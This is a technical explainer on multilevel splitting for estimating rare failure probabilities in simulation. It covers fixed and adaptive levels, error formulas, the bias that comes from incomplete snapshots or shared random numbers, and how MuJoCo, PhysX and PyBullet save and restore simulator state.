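# Saving, Restarting and Repeating Simulations for Multilevel Splitting

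## Multilevel splitting and the operations it asks of a simulator

Multilevel splitting is a simulation method for estimating the probability of a rare event. It starts a batch of random runs, abandons those that stay far from the event, copies those that come close, and continues each copy with fresh random numbers. After several rounds the event occurs often, and the fractions of runs that got through each round give an estimate of its probability under the original process. *Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation* (L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin, 2006) lists estimating radiation leakage through a shield as the method's main use, along with estimating losses in telecommunication networks and near-collisions between aircraft. When the simulated system contains an agent, such as an autopilot or a driving policy, the rare event is usually a failure of that agent.

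Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris described the idea in 1951, while studying how particles pass through matter. *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1999) quotes their scheme, in which a particle entering a more important region split in two, each half carrying half the weight. M. and J. Villén-Altamirano rediscovered the method in 1991 for telecommunication traffic and named it RESTART, short for repetitive simulation trials after reaching thresholds. Users of these versions had to choose the thresholds beforehand. *Adaptive Particle Techniques and Rare Event Estimation* (Cérou and Guyader, 2007) presented adaptive multilevel splitting, which uses the runs themselves to set the thresholds.

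### The cost of waiting for failures

An episode is one run of the agent and simulator, from a starting situation to a time limit or some other end. The randomness comes from sensor noise, weather, the behavior of other traffic and often the agent's own random choices. The nominal model is the probability distribution that the tester assumes for all of these. The failure probability $p$ is the probability that an episode drawn from the nominal model reaches a failure state before it ends. *Limit Theorems for the Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (Cérou, LeGland and colleagues, 2005) defines it similarly, as the probability that a random process enters a critical set before a given time. One of the paper's examples is two aircraft coming closer than the permitted distance.

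Crude Monte Carlo runs $N$ independent full episodes and takes the fraction that fail as the estimate. Its relative error, meaning the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true probability, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}.$$

Since $Np$ is the expected number of failures, precision depends on how many failures the tester sees. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures. At $p = 10^{-6}$, that means 100 million episodes, or a little over three years at one episode a second. A more typical test of 10,000 episodes would have a 99% chance of containing no failures.

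Importance sampling, the main alternative to splitting, draws the disturbances from a different distribution that makes failures more common, then weights each result to correct for the change. It can greatly reduce the computation needed, but a suitable distribution has to be found, and a poor choice can do worse than crude Monte Carlo. Splitting leaves the nominal model unchanged but requires a simulator that can restart an episode from the middle.

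### Splitting with fixed levels

A rare failure usually has more common precursors. Two aircraft that collide must first have come within ten kilometres of each other, then five, then one. A level function is a score, computed during the episode, that measures how close the episode has come to failure. The tester picks levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_m$, the last of which is the failure itself. If $p_k$ is the probability that an episode reaches $L_k$ given that it has reached $L_{k-1}$, then the failure probability is $p = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_m$, and each factor can be large enough to estimate from a modest number of runs.

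The procedure, in the version with the same number of runs at every stage, goes as follows.

1. Run $N$ episodes from the start, stopping each one when it reaches $L_1$ or when it ends without having done so.
2. Save the state of every successful run at its branch point, the first simulation step at which its score reaches the level. Discard the other runs.
3. Make $N$ new runs, the offspring, by copying the saved states about equally often.
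4. Give each of the offspring its own random numbers and continue it until it reaches $L_2$ or ends.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 from each new level until the last one.
6. Multiply the fractions that succeeded. If $R_k$ runs reached level $k$, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{R_1}{N}\cdot\frac{R_2}{N}\cdots\frac{R_m}{N}.$$

The stages are not independent, because later runs descend from earlier ones. L'Ecuyer and colleagues show by a short induction that the product is still right on average, as long as every copy continues as the original process would have.

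Garvels and Kroese (1998), in *A Comparison of RESTART Implementations*, call this version fixed effort. The older alternative, fixed splitting, makes a set number of copies of every saved state and lets the total vary. The right number is about $1/p_k$, so that on average one copy of each state reaches the next level. With $p_k = 0.1$ that is ten copies. Making twenty would double the population at each level, and making five would halve it. Testers rarely know $p_k$ in advance, so L'Ecuyer and colleagues usually prefer fixed effort in practice, even though fixed splitting is slightly better in theory with perfect settings.

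### The size of the error

For large $N$ the relative error of the product is approximately

$$\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{1-p_k}{N p_k}}.$$

Garvels and Kroese derive the variance behind this formula for an idealised case where all runs are independent and every run at a given stage has the same chance of success. Each term is the squared error of crude Monte Carlo for one of the easier events, and the terms are summed.

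With six levels, $p_k = 0.1$ at each, and $N = 1{,}000$ runs per stage, $p = 10^{-6}$ and each term is $0.9/(1{,}000 \times 0.1) = 0.009$. The six terms sum to 0.054, and the square root gives a relative error of about 23%. Crude Monte Carlo needs about 18.5 million episodes to reach the same relative error. Splitting needs 6,000 runs, 5,000 of which start partway through an episode. Six is also close to the best number of levels, which Garvels and Kroese find is about $-\ln(p)/2$, or 6.9 here, with a success probability near 0.135 at each level.

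Real applications do worse than this, because saved states differ in how dangerous they are. For the second of two stages, with $c$ copies of each saved state and $N$ runs in all, Garvels and Kroese give the variance of the success fraction as

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big\{p_2(1-p_2) + (c-1)\,\mathrm{Var}\,p_2(S)\Big\},$$

where $p_2(S)$ is the chance of reaching the next level from the saved state $S$. Suppose that 100 saved states yield ten copies each, and that the average chance of success is 0.1. If every state has exactly that chance, the second term vanishes. If instead a tenth of the states always lead to the next level and the rest never do, the variance is ten times as large, since ten copies of one state then carry no more information than a single run.

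A badly chosen level function does damage that is harder to notice. For example, the function might measure only the distance between two aircraft, when most collisions begin with a rare instrument fault that leaves the distance unchanged for a while. Few of the states saved at the first level will contain the fault, so the copying mostly multiplies harmless runs. *A Large Deviations Perspective on the Efficiency of Multilevel Splitting* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1998) proves that in situations of this kind the estimate is too low with high probability, even over a large number of runs. It is still right on average, but only because occasional results are far too high. A tester who repeats the experiment a few times and gets similar answers could easily miss the problem.

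If no run reaches the next level, there is nothing left to copy and the estimate is zero. This is called extinction, and it is more likely with small batches. With 1,000 runs per stage and $p_k = 0.1$, it practically never happens. With 20 runs per stage, which may be all that a slow simulator allows, the idealised chance of extinction at some point in the six levels is about 54%. Cérou and colleagues describe a variant that avoids extinction by launching runs at each stage until a set number have succeeded, but this makes the computing time unpredictable.

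### Levels chosen along the way

With adaptive splitting, the tester does not have to guess where to put the levels. All $N$ episodes run to their end, and the tester ranks them by the highest score each reached, keeps the best tenth, say, and discards the rest. The highest score among the discarded runs becomes the first level. To replace each discarded run, the tester copies a survivor at the point where it passed that level and continues the copy to the end of the episode. The tester then ranks the new set of $N$ runs and repeats the process. The procedure stops when the next level would lie at or beyond failure, and the estimate is $0.1$ raised to the number of completed rounds, times the fraction of the current runs that have failed.

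For a one-dimensional process with continuous paths, Cérou and Guyader show that the variance for large $N$ is the same as with fixed levels in their ideal positions, which nobody knows beforehand in a complex system. They tested the method on a random walk with a steady downward drift and a target it reaches with probability $2.4 \times 10^{-10}$. With 20,000 runs, the error was as low as 5%.

The tester can also discard far fewer runs per round, even one at a time. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2015) prove in *Analysis of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in an idealized case* that the estimate is right on average however many runs are discarded per round, in the ideal case where each replacement is an exact draw from the runs above the current level. Lecture slides by Bréhier give the variance for large $N$ as $-p^2\ln(p)/N$. For $p = 10^{-6}$ and $N = 1{,}000$, the relative error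 is about 12%, roughly half that of the six-level example. The number of replacement runs rises to about 13,800, compared with about 4,500 when nine-tenths of the runs are discarded each round.

Adaptive levels also require more storage. With a fixed level, a run can save its state when it crosses the level. An adaptive level is set only after the runs in the round have finished, when they have already passed their branch points. The tester must therefore have saved the state at every step that set a new highest score, since the branch point is always one of those steps, or have some other way to return to it.

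### Four operations and four degrees of access

Both versions use the same four operations. The first is to save the full state, which is everything in the simulator and the agent that affects the distribution of what happens next. This includes positions, speeds, events already scheduled and the agent's memory. The stored copy is called a snapshot, and in practice it may hold only the part of the state that the simulator exposes. The second operation is to restore a snapshot once for each offspring. The third is to reseed each copy with a new stream of random numbers. If the snapshot includes the state of the random number generator and nobody changes it, the offspring may all be identical. The fourth is to continue from the restored state while still evaluating the level function.

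In the fixed-level example, the tester saves about 100 states at each of five levels and restores them 5,000 times in total. Fixed effort must hold all the states of a level in memory at once. Fixed splitting can follow one run's offspring to the end before turning to the next, in which case it needs at most one saved state per level, and this can matter when a snapshot is large.

Simulators differ a good deal in how much of this they permit.

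| What the tester can do | Way back to a branch point | What can still be estimated, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Save the state and restore it | Restore the snapshot | Splitting as described above |
| Reach a state again only by replay | Rerun the episode from its start with the recorded seeds, disturbances or actions | Splitting, with every shared beginning computed again |
| Set only the inputs of a whole episode | None | Whole-run splitting, which changes the inputs and runs each changed episode from the start |
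| Only run the simulator | None | Crude Monte Carlo |

A black-box simulator, whose internal state the tester can neither read nor set, rules out only the first row. Whether the tester can use replay or must work with whole-episode inputs depends on what the inputs are. If they are a list of disturbances in time order, the tester can keep the entries up to the branch point and redraw the later ones, which amounts to replay. If a single seed or a few scenario parameters govern the whole episode, any change to them may alter the beginning as well as the end. Splitting then has to treat the inputs as one object, which is the form that *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014) analyses. Here too, the idealised error is a lower bound on the real error.

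### Determinism, seeds and realism

A simulator is deterministic if the same start, inputs and seeds always give the same episode. A seed is the number that initialises a pseudorandom generator and so fixes the sequence it produces. A simulator can be deterministic without letting the tester set the seed, for instance if it takes the seed from the computer's clock. Others may accept a seed but still produce different episodes, for instance because parallel threads finish in a varying order.

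Realism, meaning how well the simulator and the nominal model match the world, is separate from both. A crude grid world can reproduce its results exactly, while a detailed physics simulator may not. Splitting estimates the failure probability inside the simulator, so if the assumed distribution of wind gusts is wrong, a 23% relative error is relative to the simulator's failure probability, not the real one.

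The need for determinism depends on the degree of access to the simulator. Replay requires it, because a rerun that drifts from the recorded episode may never reach the branch point. Restoring a snapshot does not require determinism, since the runs continued from it should diverge, with the probabilities given by the nominal model. Crude Monte Carlo needs neither determinism nor control of seeds, provided that the episodes are independent draws from the nominal model.

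## What the mathematics requires of a restart

The splitting estimate is correct on average if every restart meets two conditions. First, the snapshot must hold the full state, so that nothing else in the episode's history would help predict what happens next. Second, the offspring must continue from that state under the nominal model, independently of one another and of all earlier runs.

A snapshot is full if it stores enough information to continue the episode with the correct probabilities. It can leave out the textures of a rendered street if neither the agent nor the physics ever uses them. It can also leave out the time remaining until a random event if the waiting time has an exponential distribution, because the remaining wait then has the same distribution however long the wait has already lasted. A timer that goes off after exactly ten seconds lacks this property, so the snapshot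 must store its reading. If the episode has a time limit, the snapshot must also store the elapsed time.

### Why the average comes out right

With a single intermediate level, the argument takes a few lines. Let $h(S)$ be the probability that an episode fails if it continues from state $S$ under the nominal model. Of $N$ episodes, $R_1$ reach the level and leave saved states $S_1, \dots, S_{R_1}$. The tester spreads the offspring evenly over these states, so the expected fraction of offspring that fail is the average of $h$ over them. Multiplying by the first-stage fraction gives

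$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat p \mid S_1,\dots,S_{R_1}\big] = \frac{R_1}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{R_1}\sum_{i=1}^{R_1} h(S_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{R_1} h(S_i).$$

The random number $R_1$ cancels, leaving an average over all $N$ original episodes. Each episode that reached the level contributes $h(S_i)$, and the others contribute zero. Each term has expected value $p$, since every failure has to pass the level first. With more levels, the same step applies at each one.

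The first condition ensures that $h$ depends on the snapshot alone, and the nominal model ensures that the offspring fail with probability $h(S)$. Offspring of the same state do not have to be independent. As long as each stage draws new random numbers, dependence between them affects only the size of the error.

*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2015) proves that the estimate from adaptive splitting is right on average, even though the tester sets each level after seeing how the runs turned out. The result holds for any level function, any number of runs and any minimum number of discards per round. The proof assumes a Markov chain, a process in discrete steps whose next state depends on the past only through the present state. For a simulator, that amounts to the full-state condition.

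Their proof follows one quantity through the algorithm. In the special case of a failure probability, it is

$$M_q = W_q\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} h(S_i), \qquad W_q = \prod_{j=1}^{q}\frac{N-K_j}{N},$$

where $K_j$ is the number of runs discarded in round $j$, the sum covers the runs that pass the current level, and $S_i$ is the state of run $i$ at its first step past it. $M_q$ is the best forecast of the final estimate from what has happened up to the current level. The next round changes three things:

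- Copying brings the $N-K$ survivors back up to $N$ runs, so each survivor is represented $N/(N-K)$ times on average. The weight shrinks by exactly the inverse factor.
- Continuing a copy from its branch point gives it a future with the same distribution as its parent's.
- Raising the level uncovers a little more of each run. Some runs turn out more dangerous than expected and others less, but the expected value of $h$ stays the same.

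The expected value of $M_{q+1}$ is therefore $M_q$, which makes the sequence a martingale. A theorem of Joseph Doob extends the result from a fixed number of rounds to the random number that the algorithm performs. Since the first forecast has expected value $p$, so does the final estimate.

In the third step, the choice of level may depend only on what the runs did up to that level, even though the tester has complete runs on disk. Ranking runs by their highest score satisfies this restriction, because checking whether a run's highest score exceeds some value only requires watching the run until it passes that value.

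The ideal case of exact draws from above the current level, which *Analysis of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in an idealized case* assumes, allows a shorter argument. Suppose that the tester discards one run per round and that scores vary continuously. Measure each score $x$ by $-\ln P(X > x)$, where $X$ is the highest score of a random episode. On this scale the scores have an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the gap between successive levels is the smallest of $N$ such variables, with mean $1/N$. The number of rounds $J$ needed to reach failure then has a Poisson distribution with mean $-N\ln p$, and

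$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)^{J}\Big] = e^{-(-N\ln p)/N} = p.$$

The same calculation gives the exact variance, $p^2(p^{-1/N}-1)$, which for large $N$ is close to the $-p^2\ln(p)/N$ quoted earlier.

Copying a survivor from its branch point does not usually produce such an exact draw. One pair of aircraft five kilometres apart may be converging while another pair at the same distance is separating, and a copy inherits its parent's prospects. The draw is exact if states with equal scores always have equal prospects, as they do when the score is the failure probability $h$ itself and the process moves continuously. But a tester who knew $h$ could evaluate it at the starting state and would not need splitting. The martingale proof does not need this assumption, so it is the one that applies to real simulators, although it does not give the size of the error.

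### The first step past the level

Simulators advance in steps, so a run usually jumps over a level instead of landing on it. If the level is a separation of 5 km, two aircraft may be 5.2 km apart at one step and 4.7 km apart at the next. The standard rule is to branch at 4.7 km, from the exact state at that step. The size of the jump also matters. Glasserman and colleagues analyse a queue in which several customers can arrive at once, so it may pass a threshold by one customer or by several. They keep track of the queue's state on crossing a threshold, because the chance of reaching the next one depends on that state.

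A small random walk shows what goes wrong at other branch points. The walk starts at 1 and moves up or down by 1 with equal probability. It fails if it reaches 4 and ends safely if it reaches 0, so the failure probability is 1/4. With one intermediate level at 2, half of the runs reach the level and half of the offspring started there fail, which gives the correct product of 1/4.

Suppose the tester instead restores the state from one step earlier, when the walk was at 1, and draws fresh random numbers from there. These offspring have not reached the level, although the calculation assumes they have. They fail with probability 1/4, so the estimate is 1/8, half the true value.

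The opposite error is more tempting, because it saves storage. Instead of the many snapshots that adaptive levels call for, the tester keeps only one per run, taken where the run came closest to failure. In the random walk, a third of the runs that reach 2 get no higher, a sixth peak at 3 and half reach 4. Offspring started from these peaks fail with probability 1/2, 3/4 and 1 respectively, so the estimate is

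$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac16\cdot\tfrac34+\tfrac12\cdot 1\right)\approx 0.396,$$

which is 58% too high. The peak of a run is known only with hindsight, and the proof does not allow the branch point to depend on what happens after it.

Bréhier and colleagues describe a sound alternative to restarting from the first step past the level. Their variant goes back to the step before the crossing, redraws the crossing step until it passes the level again, and continues from there. This is also right on average, and it gives the copies of a state slightly different starting points, but it can reject many attempts if the original crossing was an unlikely jump.

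Discrete steps also produce ties. If neither an offspring nor its parent gets beyond the branch point, the two have the same highest score. The tester must then discard every run whose score is at or below the new level, even if that is more than planned, adjust the weight for the actual number discarded, and copy only runs strictly above the level. Bréhier and colleagues tested the effect of breaking these rules on a particle that drifts away from its target, using a large time step to make ties common. With 100 runs, the correct algorithm gave estimates of $3.60 \times 10^{-4}$ in an easy setting and $1.2 \times 10^{-10}$ in a hard one. A version that always discarded exactly one run per round gave $1.74 \times 10^{-4}$ and $1.4 \times 10^{-12}$, because it needed extra rounds to clear the tied runs and each extra round multiplied the estimate by another 0.99. A second faulty version, which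 also copied from states exactly at the level, gave estimates about 10% too low in the easy setting and about 50% too low in the hard one. With smaller time steps, ties become rare and both biases disappear.

### When the snapshot leaves something out

Suppose that an instrument on an aircraft has a hidden fault in 1% of episodes. An episode reaches the intermediate level with probability 0.5 if the fault is present and 0.05 if it is not. From there, failure follows with probability 0.2 in a faulty aircraft and 0.001 in a healthy one. The true failure probability is

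$$0.01\cdot0.5\cdot0.2 + 0.99\cdot0.05\cdot0.001 \approx 0.00105.$$

Almost all of it comes from the fault. If the snapshot stores positions and speeds but not the condition of the instrument, what happens after the restart depends on how the simulator sets that condition.

| Treatment of the fault at each restore | Calculation | Estimate on average |
|---|---|---|
| Restored as it was | $0.0545 \times 0.0193$ | 0.00105 |
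| Drawn again with probability 0.01 | $0.0545 \times 0.00299$ | 0.00016 |
| Reset to healthy | $0.0545 \times 0.001$ | 0.000055 |

Here 0.0545 is the probability of reaching the level. Redrawing the fault makes the estimate more than six times too low, and resetting it makes the estimate 19 times too low. Redrawing gives the wrong answer even though the simulator's fault rate of 1% is correct, because episodes with a fault are more likely to reach the level, and 9.2% of those that reach it have one. A tester who redrew the fault with probability 9.2% would get the right answer on average. In a realistic simulator, that probability depends on the entire visible history and nobody knows it, so storing the variable is much simpler.

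More runs do not remove the bias. With 100,000 runs in each of the two stages, the redrawn version has an idealised relative error of about 6%, so the tester would report 0.00016 with some confidence. The bias can also go the other way. If a restore erased an agent's memory of a hazard it had already noticed, the offspring would fail more often than the original episodes.

Repeating the whole experiment is a poor way to find such errors, because a bad level function can also give results that agree with each other and are too low. Bréhier and colleagues ran a correct algorithm six million times on a particle that could reach its target by two routes. In the hardest of their three tabulated cases, with one level function, the 100 largest results contributed about nine-tenths of the average, even though every restart was correct.

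A more direct check is to compare restored runs with uninterrupted ones at an early level, where success is still common. In the fault example, about 5,450 of 100,000 uninterrupted episodes would reach the level and about 105 would fail. If the tester restored each of the 5,450 states once and redrew the fault, only about 16 of the continuations would fail. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. The check cannot detect a hidden variable that matters only beyond the early levels.

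### Offspring that share their randomness

If the tester forgets to reseed a copied random number generator, every offspring repeats what its parent would have done. With one intermediate level, suppose that $M$ of the $R_1$ successful episodes would have gone on to fail. Copying each saved state equally often gives

$$\hat p = \frac{R_1}{N}\cdot\frac{M}{R_1} = \frac{M}{N},$$

which is exactly the crude Monte Carlo estimate from the first $N$ episodes. It is right on average, and all the later computation has added nothing to it. If the tester picks the states to copy at random, some get more copies than others, and the variance becomes approximately

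$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}+\frac{p_1^2\,p_2(1-p_2)}{N}.$$

The first term is the variance of crude Monte Carlo, and the second is the variance added by the picking. For $p_1 = p_2 = 0.1$, the sum is $0.0108/N$, compared with $0.0018/N$ for idealised splitting with fresh random numbers. The difference is much larger at $p = 10^{-6}$. With 1,000 runs per stage, 99.9% of such experiments would return zero, most of them after going extinct at the third or fourth level. The mistake is easy to recognise because all offspring of a state have the same outcome.

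Often only part of the randomness carries over. For example, the offspring may draw fresh sensor noise but all fly through the same recorded wind. Let $r$ be the correlation between the outcomes of two offspring of the same state, with success counted as 1 and failure to reach the next level as 0. If one outcome has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $R$ outcomes has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{R}\big(1+(R-1)r\big),$$

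so $R$ offspring are worth

$$R_{\text{eff}}=\frac{R}{1+(R-1)r}$$

independent ones. With $r = 0$ this is $R$, and with $r = 1$ it is 1, the case of the copied generator.

The correlation $r$ is the share of the outcome's variance that the common part explains. Suppose the recorded wind contains a strong gust with probability 0.25, and offspring reach the next level with probability 0.4 if it does and never otherwise. The average success rate is then 0.1, and the variance of one outcome is 0.09, of which the gust explains 0.03. The correlation is therefore 1/3, and ten offspring are only as informative as 2.5 independent ones. A hundred are as informative as 2.9, since $R_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed $1/r$, which is 3 here. Extra copies therefore help little, and the tester would do better to save more states or to redraw the wind as well.

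Redrawing the wind after a restart is valid only if the nominal model also redraws it during the episode. If the model draws the wind once at the start, the wind is part of the state and the copies have to share it.

Shared random numbers can also cause bias in later rounds. Suppose ten offspring fly through the same wind and their scores help to set the next level. The wind has then influenced which runs are chosen. If the descendants of those runs fly through the same wind again, their paths are not independent of that choice. The martingale proof does not cover this case because it requires each new random draw to be independent of all earlier ones.

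### No randomness left after the branch point

Some simulators draw a few random parameters at the start, such as the speed of another car or the friction of the road, and then run deterministically. Copies of a saved state then all follow the same path. Each state leads to failure with probability 0 or 1, so the result is crude Monte Carlo on the first batch, as with the copied generator. Unlike in that case, reseeding doesn't help, because the nominal model has no random events left to draw. Perturbing the copies to separate them changes the process, unless the perturbation is part of the nominal model.

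A milder version of this problem can occur in almost any simulator. Once a car is travelling at 20 metres per second with five metres to the obstacle, no plausible sensor noise will change the outcome. Levels placed after the last random event that can affect the outcome add restarts but no information, so they belong earlier in the episode.

### Whether splitting needs a deterministic simulator

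Unlike replay, restarting from a saved snapshot does not require a deterministic simulator. In their proof, Bréhier and colleagues define a restart only by the distribution of what follows the branch point, so two runs from the same state need not agree. Parallel threads that finish in varying order add randomness to a simulation, but if that randomness is independent from run to run, it acts like any other disturbance.

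Delays inside the simulator do change what the tester measures. If an autopilot fails in one episode per million under the nominal disturbances, and the delays cause four more failures per million, splitting estimates five per million. Crude Monte Carlo on the same simulator would estimate the same rate, so the restart does not cause the extra failures. A tester who regards the delays as an artefact has to remove them from the simulator.

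Simulator noise causes bias if it depends on past conditions that the snapshot doesn't save. If delays come in long bursts, a run that reached the level during a burst should usually continue in that burst. An offspring restored an hour later may run when the computer is quiet, and losing the burst then causes bias in the same way as the hidden fault. The noise must also have the same distribution at every stage. If the tester runs the first stage on a crowded machine and the later stages on an idle one, the estimate multiplies fractions from what are effectively different simulators.

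Determinism is still useful for checking a snapshot. In a deterministic simulator, the tester can restore a state with the original random stream, let it run, and compare it step by step with the uninterrupted episode. Any difference proves that the snapshot is missing something or that the restore altered something. In a noisy simulator, the two runs may differ even when the snapshot and restore are correct, so the tester has to use the statistical comparison described above.

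### The cost of saving and restoring

Sound restarts also take time. Glasserman and colleagues compare estimators by the product of their variance and the expected computing effort, since an estimator with half the variance is no better if each run takes twice as long. The time spent on snapshots belongs in the effort. If an experiment makes $n$ runs that take $c$ seconds each to simulate on average, with $n_s$ saves of $s$ seconds and $n_r$ restores of $d$ seconds, then the overhead multiplies the product by

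$$f = 1+\frac{n_s s + n_r d}{n c}.$$

The earlier example with six levels had 6,000 runs, 500 saves and 5,000 restores. If a run takes two seconds and each save or restore takes half a second, $f$ is 1.23, and the relative error for the same computing time grows by about 11%. If the simulator has to reload a large scene and each save or restore takes 20 seconds, $f$ is about 10. Splitting would still have a large advantage at $p = 10^{-6}$, where crude Monte Carlo needs about 3,000 times as many runs for the same precision. At $p = 10^{-3}$, with three levels, crude Monte Carlo needs only about 12 times as many runs, and slow restores could eliminate nearly all of the advantage.

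The number of saves and restores depends on the version of the method. Glasserman and colleagues note that in RESTART a run splits every time it crosses a threshold, even one it has reached before, so a run that hovers around a threshold causes repeated saves and restores. Adaptive splitting restores once per replacement run but may save far more often. In the earlier example with about 13,800 replacement runs, it would make nearly 600,000 saves if each run set a new highest score at 40 steps.

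The tester can save fewer states by rounding the score to a coarse scale and saving only when the rounded score rises. The estimate remains correct on average because the proof holds for any level function. However, rounding produces more ties, which lead to larger discards and a higher risk of extinction.

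## What simulator documentation and source code show about saving state

Most simulators can save a state in some form, but few save everything that a restart needs. The state that changes during an episode is often spread over the physics engine, the Python code around it and the agent, so a tester who copies only one of these gets a partial snapshot. This section starts with MuJoCo, an open-source physics engine that robotics researchers use widely, because its documentation is unusually exact on this point.

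### MuJoCo's model and data

MuJoCo divides a simulation into two data structures. The compiled model, `mjModel`, describes the scene, including shapes, masses, joints, friction and solver settings. `mjData` holds everything that changes as the simulation runs. MuJoCo's *Simulation* chapter contrasts this with most other simulators, where the state is often distributed among several objects. A simulation step reads `mjModel` and writes only to `mjData`, so many copies of `mjData` can share one model.

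This keeps snapshots small. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Replicate What Varies*, measured both structures in simulated household tasks. In the drawer-closing task from RoboCasa365, a collection of kitchen tasks, the model and its assets took 539 MiB. The main `mjData` buffer took at most 2.07 MiB across the RoboCasa365 tasks they measured.

However, many robot experiments randomly draw an object's friction or mass at the start of each episode and write it into `mjModel`. If the nominal model includes that draw, the value is part of the full state, but a copy of `mjData` omits it. If another episode changes the friction before offspring are restored, they will run with the wrong friction, which biases the estimate in the same way as the redrawn instrument fault.

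Running many environments at once makes this mistake easier to make. *MuJoCoUni* (Jia and Wu, 2026) describes an extension of MuJoCo that keeps thousands of environments in a pool, each with its own copy of the model. If the tester restores a state from environment 12 into environment 40, the offspring runs with the friction of environment 40. The pool's reset function accepts new values for mass, friction, gravity and motor gains, so the tester can pass the right ones along with the state.

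Rebuilding the scene from a record of the episode is no safer. Hao and colleagues found that RoboCasa365's reconstruction code restored some recorded details and resampled others, so the rebuilt scene could differ from the recorded episode without any error message.

### What belongs in a MuJoCo snapshot

Given the model, the next step depends on the following parts of `mjData`.

| Component | What it holds | Possible effect of leaving it out |
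|---|---|---|
| Positions and velocities | The pose and motion of every joint | The offspring starts somewhere else |
| Actuator activation | The internal state of actuators such as artificial muscles | A tensed muscle starts slack |
| History buffer | Past control and sensor values, in models with delays | Delayed signals arrive from another run |
| Time | The simulated clock | A controller that follows a timetable jumps to the wrong entry |
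| Plug-in state | Variables of add-on modules | Depends on the module |
| User inputs | Controls, outside forces, constraints switched on or off, user data | A gust stops, or a welded grip comes loose |
| Warm start | Accelerations from the previous step, which give the contact solver its first guess | Small numerical differences |

MuJoCo's documentation uses the term "integration state" for the set of values that, together with the model, determines a simulation's next step. The functions `mj_getState` and `mj_setState` copy this state out and back in. Both can also copy only some of its components, so a call can succeed while leaving out something important. Gymnasium, a standard interface for training agents, defines the state spaces of its MuJoCo environments by positions and velocities alone. Saving only those may be nearly enough for a simple robot with direct motors, but not for one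 with muscles or delayed sensors.

The integration state is much smaller than `mjData`. For a robot with 50 joints, 50 motors and 30 bodies, it contains about 430 numbers, or 3.4 kB. Outside forces on the bodies account for 180 of these numbers, which the tester can leave out if the experiment never uses them. The nearly 600,000 saves in the earlier adaptive splitting example would take about 2 GB at this size, but more than a terabyte if each save copied a full 2 MiB buffer.

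The warm start matters less than the other components. MuJoCo finds contact forces with an iterative solver, which starts from the accelerations of the previous step. Since the problem has only one solution, a solver that runs to convergence gets practically the same answer from any starting guess. The last digits may still differ, and in systems with contact such differences grow exponentially. If they grew tenfold every half second, an error of $10^{-16}$ metres would reach a millimetre after 6.5 seconds. A bit-for-bit comparison would fail, but the failure probability would hardly change, since the offspring diverge from their parent anyway. But some users of MJX, the version of MuJoCo for graphics processors and similar hardware, cap the iterations so that the solver stops before it converges. The forces then depend noticeably on the starting guess, and the warm start matters as much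 as any other part of the state.

A snapshot is also valid for only one version of the software. According to the MuJoCo documentation, simulations are exactly reproducible within a single version, but small numerical differences between releases are common. A tester should not upgrade partway through an experiment that runs for several weeks.

### Stale values and sleeping objects

After `mj_setState`, the contacts and sensor readings in `mjData` are still those of the previous state. The next step updates them, as does `mj_forward`, which recomputes them without advancing time. The tutorial *Restoring the MuJoCo State* recommends calling `mj_forward` after every restore. Otherwise, the agent may choose its first action based on another episode's sensor readings, and the level function may return another episode's score.

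Calling `mj_forward` after a restore can introduce a small mismatch. An ordinary MuJoCo step computes the sensor values before it moves the bodies, so between steps the readings are one time step old. After the call, they are current. If the agent reads them directly from `mjData`, the offspring's first action uses newer information than its parent had. The tester can avoid this by saving the last observation with the state, or by calling `mj_forward` before every reading in every run.

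MuJoCo also has an option that saves computing time by letting objects at rest sleep. The ordinary restore functions wake them. This is usually harmless, but an object that begins the episode asleep may hang in mid-air until something touches it, and waking it makes it fall. The only way to keep objects asleep when restoring is to copy all of `mjData`, which is slower.

MuJoCo automatically resets the simulation if positions, velocities or accelerations become invalid or too large. An offspring that is close to failure in a violent collision may therefore return to the starting position and be counted as safe. The reset also sets the simulated clock to zero, so testers can easily find these runs by checking the clock.

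Restoring a MuJoCo state takes very little time. Jia and Wu reset 4,096 copies of a four-legged robot in 3.5 milliseconds on a desktop-class processor with 16 threads, or about 0.85 microseconds per copy. Their pool simulates about 1.2 million steps per second, so a restore takes about as long as one step. A plain Python loop took 53 milliseconds for the same resets, or roughly the time of 15 steps per copy. In runs of 1,000 steps, even the Python loop would add less than 2% to the computing time. By default, the pool returns a state without the warm start, so a tester who wants exact repeats has to check how the pool sets it.

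### Contact caches in PhysX and PyBullet

When two boxes touch, a physics engine can find the contact points from scratch at every step or update the points from the previous step. The stored points and the forces computed at them make up a contact cache. The cache saves time but makes the next step depend on more than positions and velocities. MuJoCo rebuilds its list of contacts at every step and carries over only the warm start.

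PhysX, the NVIDIA engine behind Isaac Sim and the standard physics of the Unity game engine, keeps contact information. NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* describes an incremental method, the persistent contact manifold, as the default since PhysX 3.4. According to NVIDIA's *Known Physics Limitations*, users cannot currently save the engine's internal contact state to a scene file or restore it from one, so a simulation resumed from a state saved during contact may run differently from the original. NVIDIA advises users who need determinism to restart the simulation from the beginning, which for splitting means replay.

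Many failures involve contact, so many branch points do too. For a box resting on the floor, losing the cache probably makes little difference after a step or two. A gripper holding a glass by friction alone is more sensitive to the loss. If the first step after each restore computes slightly different forces, the glass could slip a little every time, and the tester would overestimate how often the robot drops it. NVIDIA gives no figures for these effects, so testers have to measure them in their own scenes.

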